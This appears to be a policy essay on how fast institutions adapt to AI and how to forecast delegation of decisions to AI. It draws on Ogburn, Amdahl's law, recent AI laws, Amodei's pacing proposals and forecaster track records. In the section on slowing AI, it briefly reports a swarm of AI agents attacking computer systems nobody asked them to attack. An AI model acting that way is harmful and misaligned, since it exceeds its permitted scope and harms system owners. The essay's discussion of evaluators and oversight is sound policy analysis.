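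Workers' compensation laws, which pay injured workers without a lawsuit, dealt with most of this problem. Ogburn estimated that the United States came to need such laws sometime between 1850 and 1870 and had them by about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. The end date is fairly firm, because no state had a law in force before 1910 and 42 of the 48 did by January 1922. The start date is much less certain, because Ogburn had no accident statistics for 1870. He applied the 1913 death rate to the 3.5 million men working in industry, transport and trade in 1870, and got about 3,500 deaths a year.

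The first state laws took at least forty years to appear, which accounted for most of the lag. Once a few states had acted, nearly all the others followed within about ten years. Forecasters should therefore estimate separately how long the first laws will take and how long the rest will take to follow.

Ogburn attributed the wait to obstacles such as legislatures that met only every two years, and to one group needing the law while others would have to pay for it. Courts also struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Ignorance does not explain the wait, since Germany had a compensation plan by 1884. An AI system in 1870 could have drafted a good law in minutes, but legislators who listened to employers would still have had to vote for it.

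The word "lag" also suggests that everyone agrees where society should end up. Briggle and Mitcham, in *Cultural Lag*, object that adapting to technology involves decisions about what a good life is, as well as the technical work of catching up. For example, a country that never lets AI sentence criminals may have decided against it rather than fallen behind.

### Speeding up a single decision

Suppose a transport agency takes ten months to decide whether to build a tram line. Analysis takes 80% of that time, and hearings and votes take 20%. If AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole decision:

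1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 100) = 4.8

The eight months of analysis shrink to about two and a half days, but the two months of hearings and votes remain. Even instant analysis would make the decision only five times faster. If analysis took two and a half days and the hearings and votes were cut to one month, the decision would be 9.3 times faster. Once analysis takes only days, changing the procedure would therefore save far more time than a better model.

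The calculation also assumes that the number of proposals stays the same. Suppose the agency can hold 100 hearings a year, and AI makes analysis easier, which raises the number of proposals to 150 a year. After two years 100 proposals are waiting, so the next applicant has to wait a year for a hearing, and the decision takes longer than it did before AI.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), expects something similar with new medicines. Drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, partly because the agencies assume that most will fail. AI could produce many more candidates and "simply jam or overload this system". He proposes that agencies decide now what evidence they would need before accepting a computer simulation in place of, for example, some animal tests.

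### Which delays are worth keeping

Some slow steps are waste, such as a five-week wait for a manager to sign a finished file. Others are slow because they give people time to object. An agency could tell them apart by recording how often each step changes the result. If objections raised during a six-week notice period change a tenth of decisions, and the wait for a signature changes none, the agency should cut the wait for a signature first.

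This measure misses some benefits. Appeals may rarely overturn decisions but still make officials more careful. People who lose may accept a decision because somebody heard them, even if the hearing didn't change the outcome. Some delays exist to stop a majority from acting in a panic, such as a rule that a legislature must vote twice, several months apart.

Shorter deadlines can also be unfair. If a developer's AI system can answer a 400-page report overnight, the developer will accept a one-week deadline, while a tenant without such a system still needs a month. Giving the tenant the same tools might make the shorter deadline fair, but only if the tenant knows how to use them.

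MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a harmful delay in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced. They suggest one cause may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. The rule could account for only about half the delay, and agency staff needed some of that time to check the data anyway. Still, a notice period that makes sense for an ordinary drug may be too long in an epidemic, and the agency could set in advance a shorter one for emergencies.

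### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In this version, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations during the real crisis, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their decision would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

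If everything sped up equally, people would make the same decisions sooner, but human thinking and conversation are hard to speed up, and many institutions have fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also imagine a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, a member of the US House of Representatives would face 20 years' worth of new technology in each two-year term.

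The argument is weak where it assumes that technology could keep up this pace while institutions did not. A new drug needs trials and a new power station needs permits, so slow agencies would also slow the technologies they control. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that mathematics and computer science would progress faster than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. The gap between technology and institutions should therefore be widest for things people can use without permission, such as software for cyberattacks, and much smaller for reactors or medicines.

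Amodei makes the same point about Congress. In the several years that Congress can take to pass a law, he writes, AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He grants that slowness is often good, because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. He also admits that early laws might have missed the real dangers, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form those would take. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. By June 2026 he wanted mandatory outside testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

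Amodei wants faster rules for AI and fewer obstacles to the products AI helps invent. Both would benefit an AI company that expects to pass the tests and sell to drug makers. Even so, his history of the disclosure laws shows that a legislature faces a difficult choice between acting before it understands a technology and acting after many people depend on it.

### How long recent AI measures took

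The laws in the table took from one year to almost four to go from proposal to the first date companies had to comply. The last column shows how much AI's time horizon would grow over the same period if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026.

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Companies comply from | Total time | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
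| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Mid-2024 | February 2025 (first rules) | 46 months | 7,000 times |
| US Take It Down Act | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 | 23 months | 84 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 69 times |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 10 times |
| White House accord (voluntary) | – | September 2026 | December 2026 | 3 months | 1.8 times |

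AI improved more slowly while the EU was working on its AI Act, but even at seven months per doubling, the time horizon would have grown about 95-fold. That was enough to change what the law had to cover. The original proposal came before ChatGPT and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them before passing it.

These times are measured from a formal proposal, so they leave out the wait before it, which made up most of Ogburn's lag. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. California took 23 months instead of 12 if the count starts when that bill was introduced.

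How fast a law passes seems to depend more on agreement than on technical difficulty. The Take It Down Act requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, and Congress passed it almost unanimously in under a year. Congress has found it much harder to agree on broader rules for AI. The national AI policy framework that the White House (2026) put forward was still only a proposal in July.

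The spread of disclosure laws from state to state looks more like the second part of Ogburn's case. New York adopted its law three months after California, and Illinois passed one in early 2026. Three states are too few to show that the rest will follow, especially since Congress might override state laws.

The White House accord was fastest because it needed no legislature. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September. It calls for the companies to police themselves through four layers of checks, some carried out by outsiders and independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord originally had no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies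 have since agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee.

The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish, and the companies can ignore all of it without breaking a law. Quick measures are also often easy to undo. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. A forecaster should therefore record how soon a measure arrives, how binding it is and how long it lasts.

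### Customs

Customs have no date of adoption, so researchers often use polls to estimate how fast they change. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71% did in 2023. That was an unusually large change in opinion, and it took 27 years. People can start using a chatbot on their own, but a shared view of whether machines should be allowed to judge people could take as long to form.

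The economist Robin Hanson doubts that modern customs are changing for the better. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that selection once preserved useful norms, because the world had many small cultures and those with harmful norms tended to shrink, lose wars or copy their neighbours. Today a few large cultures share many of the same norms, and wealth and peace protect them from the results of bad ones. Norms still change quickly, but little removes the harmful ones. When a firm with a bad culture goes bankrupt, a better one replaces it, but a whole civilization has few competitors left. Hanson's main example is falling birth rates.

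Hanson thinks AI might change this. For example, companies could run many AI systems with different norms, and the systems whose norms worked badly would lose business and disappear within months. That would restore both variety and competition, and would do so faster than any human culture has.

But selection favors norms that spread, whether or not they are good for anyone. Slave-owning societies lasted for thousands of years, and it took campaigns, revolts and wars to end legal slavery. Competition between AI systems might likewise reward whatever wins customers or computing power, even as people lose influence over the result. AI could also reduce cultural variety if most systems ran on the same few models. Birth rates are ambiguous evidence of bad norms, because people who have fewer children may be doing what they want. Hanson's argument is a good reason not to assume that a new custom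 is an improvement, but it is hard to test because few separate cultures are left to compare and the effects take generations to appear.

Tyler Cowen, another economist, is more concerned with organizations. He thinks people will have to rebuild their institutions to suit AI, and that this will take a long time. Factories needed new layouts before they benefited much from electric motors, and an agency designed around paper files and signatures may need just as much rebuilding. A new firm can organize itself around AI from the start and take customers from an old one. Nobody can start a rival tax office or supreme court, so Cowen's view is more convincing for governments than for firms. But "a long time" is too vague to score as a forecast. A better question would be when half of US states will have rewritten their general laws on agency decisions to cover decisions made by AI.

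### Using AI to deliberate faster

AI could shorten hearings as well as analysis if it helped large groups find out what they agree on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test, Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine". Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticize the draft that wins on these predicted rankings, and the system revises it.

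More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. These effects are modest, and the mediators were participants assigned the role, not professionals. The system's main advantage is scale. If 1,000 residents each spoke for five minutes about a tram line, the hearing would last 83 hours. Two hundred groups of five could hold their discussions on the same evening, and the council would have 200 statements by the next morning, though it would still have to decide what to do about them.

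Argyle and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler tool in online conversations between Americans who disagreed about gun control. Before a person sent a message, an AI assistant suggested more polite or understanding ways to phrase it. People whose partners had the assistant reported better conversations, but their views on guns did not change. That result may suit a public hearing, where people need to listen to one another but not to agree.

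In 2015 Taiwan's government used software to help decide how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. It asked the public for their views on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. Polis grouped people by how they voted and highlighted statements that different groups supported. The online discussion took about a month, and the new rules followed in 2016. This was before modern language models, but the case fits the tram example because the software sped up one step and the official process took most of the remaining time.

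AI can also slow public consultation. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models make fake comments easier to write and harder to recognize. An agency that wants to hear from real residents may have to check identities, which takes time and discourages some people from commenting.

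MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start building and testing tools for better decisions before the need is urgent, because they think some choices will come before AI is good enough to help with them. A parliament that first tries an AI mediator during a crisis would also have no record of the mediator's mistakes.

### Slowing AI down

The other way to narrow the gap is to give institutions more time. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could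 greatly reduce the danger, and would also give the public more time to deliberate.

His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each leading AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which is legally difficult without government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

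In November, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would pace the development of the most advanced models. The law would also slow recursive self-improvement by barring a company, for the first 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that such a law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further.

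Anthropic has taken smaller steps of its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve future ones.

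The AI Futures Project estimated what these measures would achieve, using the model behind its forecast of an automated researcher. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median delays:

| Measure | Fully automated AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
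| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the six weeks, so the company can use existing models to find improvements for the next model. A waiting period has a larger effect because it interrupts the loop in which each new model is used to help build the next.

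Even the longer waiting period gains only two months, less than a quarter of the time California took to pass SB 53 after its introduction. That estimate also assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A two-month delay could help a legislature that was about to vote, but not one that had yet to write a bill. However, a pause can have other benefits. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, they were worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived at almost the same time.

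Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China, so the two countries would probably need an agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build powerful AI safely, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

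Karpf (2026) raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that AI companies should not design their own regulation. He accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, which can abandon any that become inconvenient. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Without that, he argues, evaluators who earn much less than the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He expects the arrangement to be more like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

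Anthropic removed key evidence from METR's October assessment of the company before it was published, which partly supports Karpf's argument. The November proposals answer some of his criticism, because they would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a dangerous model. But they are not yet law, so Anthropic can still withdraw its own commitments. The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire by 31 December will be an early test of his argument. Their independence will depend on who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they can publish findings against a company's wishes.

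## Weighing the forecasters and working out a range of dates

Forecasting when AI will take over some kind of decision requires estimating how capable AI will be and how soon organizations will delegate to it. People have published estimates of both since at least 1960 and have made different mistakes about each.

### Simon on managers and machines

Herbert Simon addressed a similar question in a 1960 essay, *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* Its main prediction, quoted in Langlois (2002), *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, was that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organization in "much less than twenty-five years". His more famous line is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date it to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, but Muehlhauser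 (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960. Both deadlines passed more than forty years ago, and machines still cannot do all of that work.

However, Simon expected firms to divide work by comparative advantage, giving machines the jobs where their lead over people is largest rather than every job they could do. In his example, computers are a hundred times as fast as executives at investment decisions and ten times as fast at handling employees' grievances. Suppose an executive can do one of either in an hour. If a computer spends an hour on investments instead of grievances, it makes a hundred more decisions and settles ten fewer grievances. Executives can settle those ten grievances by making ten fewer decisions, which leaves the firm with ninety more decisions overall. The firm therefore gets more done when computers make the investment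 decisions and executives handle the grievances, even though computers are faster at both.

This argument depends on computer time being scarce. A firm that can cheaply run as many copies of a model as it likes can give AI both jobs, unless employees insist on talking to a person.

Simon predicted how work would change much better than he predicted when. He expected fewer people to do an organization's day-to-day work, and more to maintain its systems, design its products or deal with other people. Langlois thought in 2002 that these predictions had held up remarkably well. Simon also expected the work of human eyes, hands and legs to be harder to automate than problem-solving. That order now looks right, but he expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving within ten years, which was too soon. Langlois also predicted that it would keep making economic sense to build machines for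 narrow sets of tasks. Language models are evidence against this, since one model can write contracts, programs and proofs.

Simon was also too optimistic in other forecasts. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) put average income at $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, which implies growth of 3.5% a year. If he meant constant prices, that is well above the long-run growth rate of US GDP per person, which is about 2%. He also argued in the letter that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs, and decades of automation have since passed without lasting mass unemployment.

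Simon's confidence was atypical of his field. Muehlhauser describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists about when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years, or after 2022. The largest group was right, although few people now quote its forecast.

### How recent forecasts turned out

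Over the past 18 months, most forecasters have instead underestimated the pace of AI progress. In October 2026 Todd, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the pace most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, and the developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

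| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
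| Share of work that people do with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | Not by now | Not yet |

Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, underestimated AI revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. In other respects, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

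Todd gives two reasons for the slow forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many people assumed it would partly fade. Todd had also misread low test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%, and four more doublings would take a model from 4% to 64%. Someone who sees only a two-point gain might expect 6% next.

These misses are correlated. If progress is faster than expected, mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue all exceed their forecasts, so the table is closer to one large mistake than to four. Todd also chose the forecasts and graded some that Todd had made, though two of those are among the worst misses in the table.

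Most of the scores are for forecasts of capability and revenue, which are weak evidence about how institutions change. A company may pay for AI but use it only for advice. The errors also get smaller towards the bottom of the table. AI's FrontierMath score was almost three times Todd's forecast, and the share of AI-assisted work was 1.4 times the usual forecast. Forecasters were right that GDP and employment would not change much, though that was easy to get right over 18 months. The record is still a good reason to expect capability sooner than most forecasters do, but only a weak reason to expect delegation sooner.

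### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecasts adoption. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, as well as the general public. In 2025, the panel forecast that generative AI would assist 4% of US work hours that year, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to a prediction-market page titled *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* The actual figure for 2025 was higher. If the experts were right about the growth rate and wrong only about the starting point, the share would reach about 26% in 2030.

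Assisted hours are a poor measure of delegation. An analyst who asks a chatbot to check a price list adds to the total. If the firm then lets AI set the prices and moves the analyst to other work, those assisted hours disappear, even though AI now has more control over the prices.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public about AI's wider effects over the next 20 years. About 58% of the experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 37% of the public, while 39% of the public thought it would make people worse at them. About two-thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at personal relationships. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities that their views are correct.

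The same survey suggests that superforecasters' views are moving closer to the experts'. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years before the experts' median date. AI may already have reached that level, since METR's November figure suggests a time horizon of about nine hours at that success rate.

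### Dates from named forecasters

Forecasts run from next year to the next century. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports a date from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports one from Shane Legg, who founded the company with Hassabis. Robin Hanson gave the most distant date much earlier, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019).

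| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | An AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | An affordable system on the market that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
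| Experts on the panel | The same | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Hanson, in 2019 | Human-level AI | 2119 or later |

Different definitions explain much of the gap between Legg and the panel, but not why Hassabis's forecast is so much earlier than the panel's. He has proposed a very demanding test of whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, so he and the panel probably disagree about how fast AI will improve.

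Narayanan and Kapoor mainly doubt that organizations will adopt AI quickly, but Hanson doubted that the capability itself was near. He noted that earlier AI booms had also produced impressive demonstrations, and that most innovation comes in many small steps. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it could arrive in a single unpredictable leap, the chance would be 0.5% every year, including next year, but if it needs thousands of small steps, the chance next year is close to zero.

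Hanson seems to have been right that AI would advance in small steps, since most measures of AI have risen along fairly smooth curves. But small steps can come quickly. For example, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. AI's mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to defend a forecast of a century or more for mental work, though Hanson may have changed his mind since 2019.

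Forecasts in the press need particular care. In the headline of Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". People who put the chance at 5% and people who put it at 80% could both agree with that. Quotations can also be wrong. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, according to Muehlhauser.

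### Incentives, shared sources and forecasts that change events

Hassabis and Legg work for a company that benefits when investors and recruits believe AGI is near. Todd's evidence suggests correcting their forecasts modestly rather than ignoring them. Developments that company leaders forecast six months ahead took one to three times as long as they expected. Applying the same correction to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years gives a range of late 2028 to late 2035, though nobody has checked the correction over such long periods. Skeptics have incentives too, since some sell forecasts made by people or books about slow change. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

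A long list of forecasts may also contain much less evidence than it seems to. Muehlhauser looked at a collection of individual AI forecasts and found that about 70% came from the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, or the people one interviewer spoke to in 2011 and 2012. Forecasters who read the same reports and talk to one another tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* forecasts is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

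*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, ten of them give as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred give as much as just under two. Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and projections from computing power as independent methods, and treat the move towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because all three show it. But people who answer surveys and bet in markets have usually seen the projections, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Sarma and colleagues themselves complain that the field relies on a narrow set of methods.

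Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a consultant tells a supermarket chain that most of its competitors will let AI set their prices by 2030, the chain may start earlier than it had planned. A warning can instead lead to a law that prevents the harm, and the forecast will then look like a false alarm. Forecasters can partly deal with this by making conditional forecasts, as Sarma and colleagues also recommend. For example, they can give one probability if a legislature requires human approval of prices and another if it does not.

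### A worked estimate

Pricing and budgeting are a useful case because every large firm does both. A forecaster could ask:

> By 31 December 2030, will more than half of US firms with at least 1,000 employees let AI set both their prices and their departments' budgets, without a person approving each decision?

Managers could still set the total budget and the highest price. Software that only follows pricing rules written by managers would not count, since many firms have used it for years. A survey of randomly chosen firms could settle the question.

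The estimate has two parts. One is the probability that AI becomes capable, meaning that it sets prices and budgets at least as well as a typical large firm's managers do with their usual software. The other is the probability that most firms delegate, given that AI is capable. Multiplying them gives the probability of both:

| By the end of | AI is capable | Most firms delegate, if AI is capable | Both |
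|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 2035 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2045 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 |

The inputs are illustrative. The first column is high because pricing brings quick feedback. The second starts low because departments bargain over budgets, and because firms that set budgets once a year will do so only about four more times before the end of 2030.

If we draw straight lines between these points, the probability passes 25% in 2032, 50% in 2037 and 75% in 2045. That leaves roughly one chance in four that it happens after 2045 or never.

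Todd's results suggest raising the capability estimate, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 for 2030 increases the answer only from 14% to 18%, and even an estimate of 1 would give 20%. Raising the delegation estimate by the same amount, from 0.2 to 0.4, gives 28%. For this question, a forecaster would therefore learn more from asking finance directors what would persuade them to delegate than from working out whether AI will be capable in 2028 or 2029.

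This is partly a result of the chosen numbers. Halving either capability or delegation halves the answer, so neither matters more in general. Delegation matters more here because its estimate is low and has more room to rise. The difference is smaller by 2035, when ten more points of capability would add five points to the answer and ten more points of delegation would add nine.

### Why the two parts move together

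Multiplying the two probabilities is correct even though the events are not independent, because the second probability already assumes that AI is capable. But the second probability should change when we learn something about the first. A firm that could rely on AI from 2027 would have three years to test it before the deadline, but almost no time if it had to wait until late 2030.

Suppose the 0.7 consists of a 0.35 chance that AI becomes capable by the end of 2027 and a 0.35 chance that it does so in the following three years. If most firms would delegate by 2030 with a probability of 0.35 in the early case and 0.05 in the late one, the total is the same as before:

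0.35 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.14

Suppose new evidence raises the chance of the early case to 0.55 and lowers the chance of the late case to 0.15. AI is no more likely to be capable by 2030, but the answer rises to 20% because firms would probably have more time.

Firms might also delegate before AI is good enough, perhaps to cut costs. A 2% chance of that in the futures where AI is not yet capable would add 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.6 percentage points. The addition would be larger in an industry where firms copy one another quickly.

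### Updating the estimate

To update a forecast on new evidence, a forecaster can estimate how many times more likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not, then multiply the old odds by that ratio. Suppose a forecaster gives a 14% probability that most large firms will let AI set their prices and budgets by 2030. The odds are 0.14 to 0.86, or about 0.16. A survey in 2028 then finds that 15% of large firms already do so, and the forecaster thinks this result is three times as likely if most firms will do so by 2030 as it is if they won't. The odds rise to about 0.49, a probability of about 33%.

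A new model with twice the time horizon should usually change the estimate much less, because such a model is likely to appear whether or not firms delegate. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises the estimate only from 14% to 15%.

Some events change one of the inputs directly. For example, the delegation estimate of 0.2 could come from a 25% chance that Congress requires human approval of prices and budgets, with delegation at 0.05 under such a law and 0.25 without it. The answer would then fall to 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5%, if Congress passed the law, and rise to 0.7 × 0.25, or 17.5%, if Congress clearly rejected it.

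Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. That would be a good reason to raise the capability estimate, but a forecast of who makes decisions also needs warning signs about delegation, such as insurers starting to cover losses from AI-set budgets. Deciding beforehand how much each sign should change the estimate makes it harder to explain away unwelcome results. Keeping a list of the evidence already used also helps, because ten news stories about the same survey should change the estimate only once.
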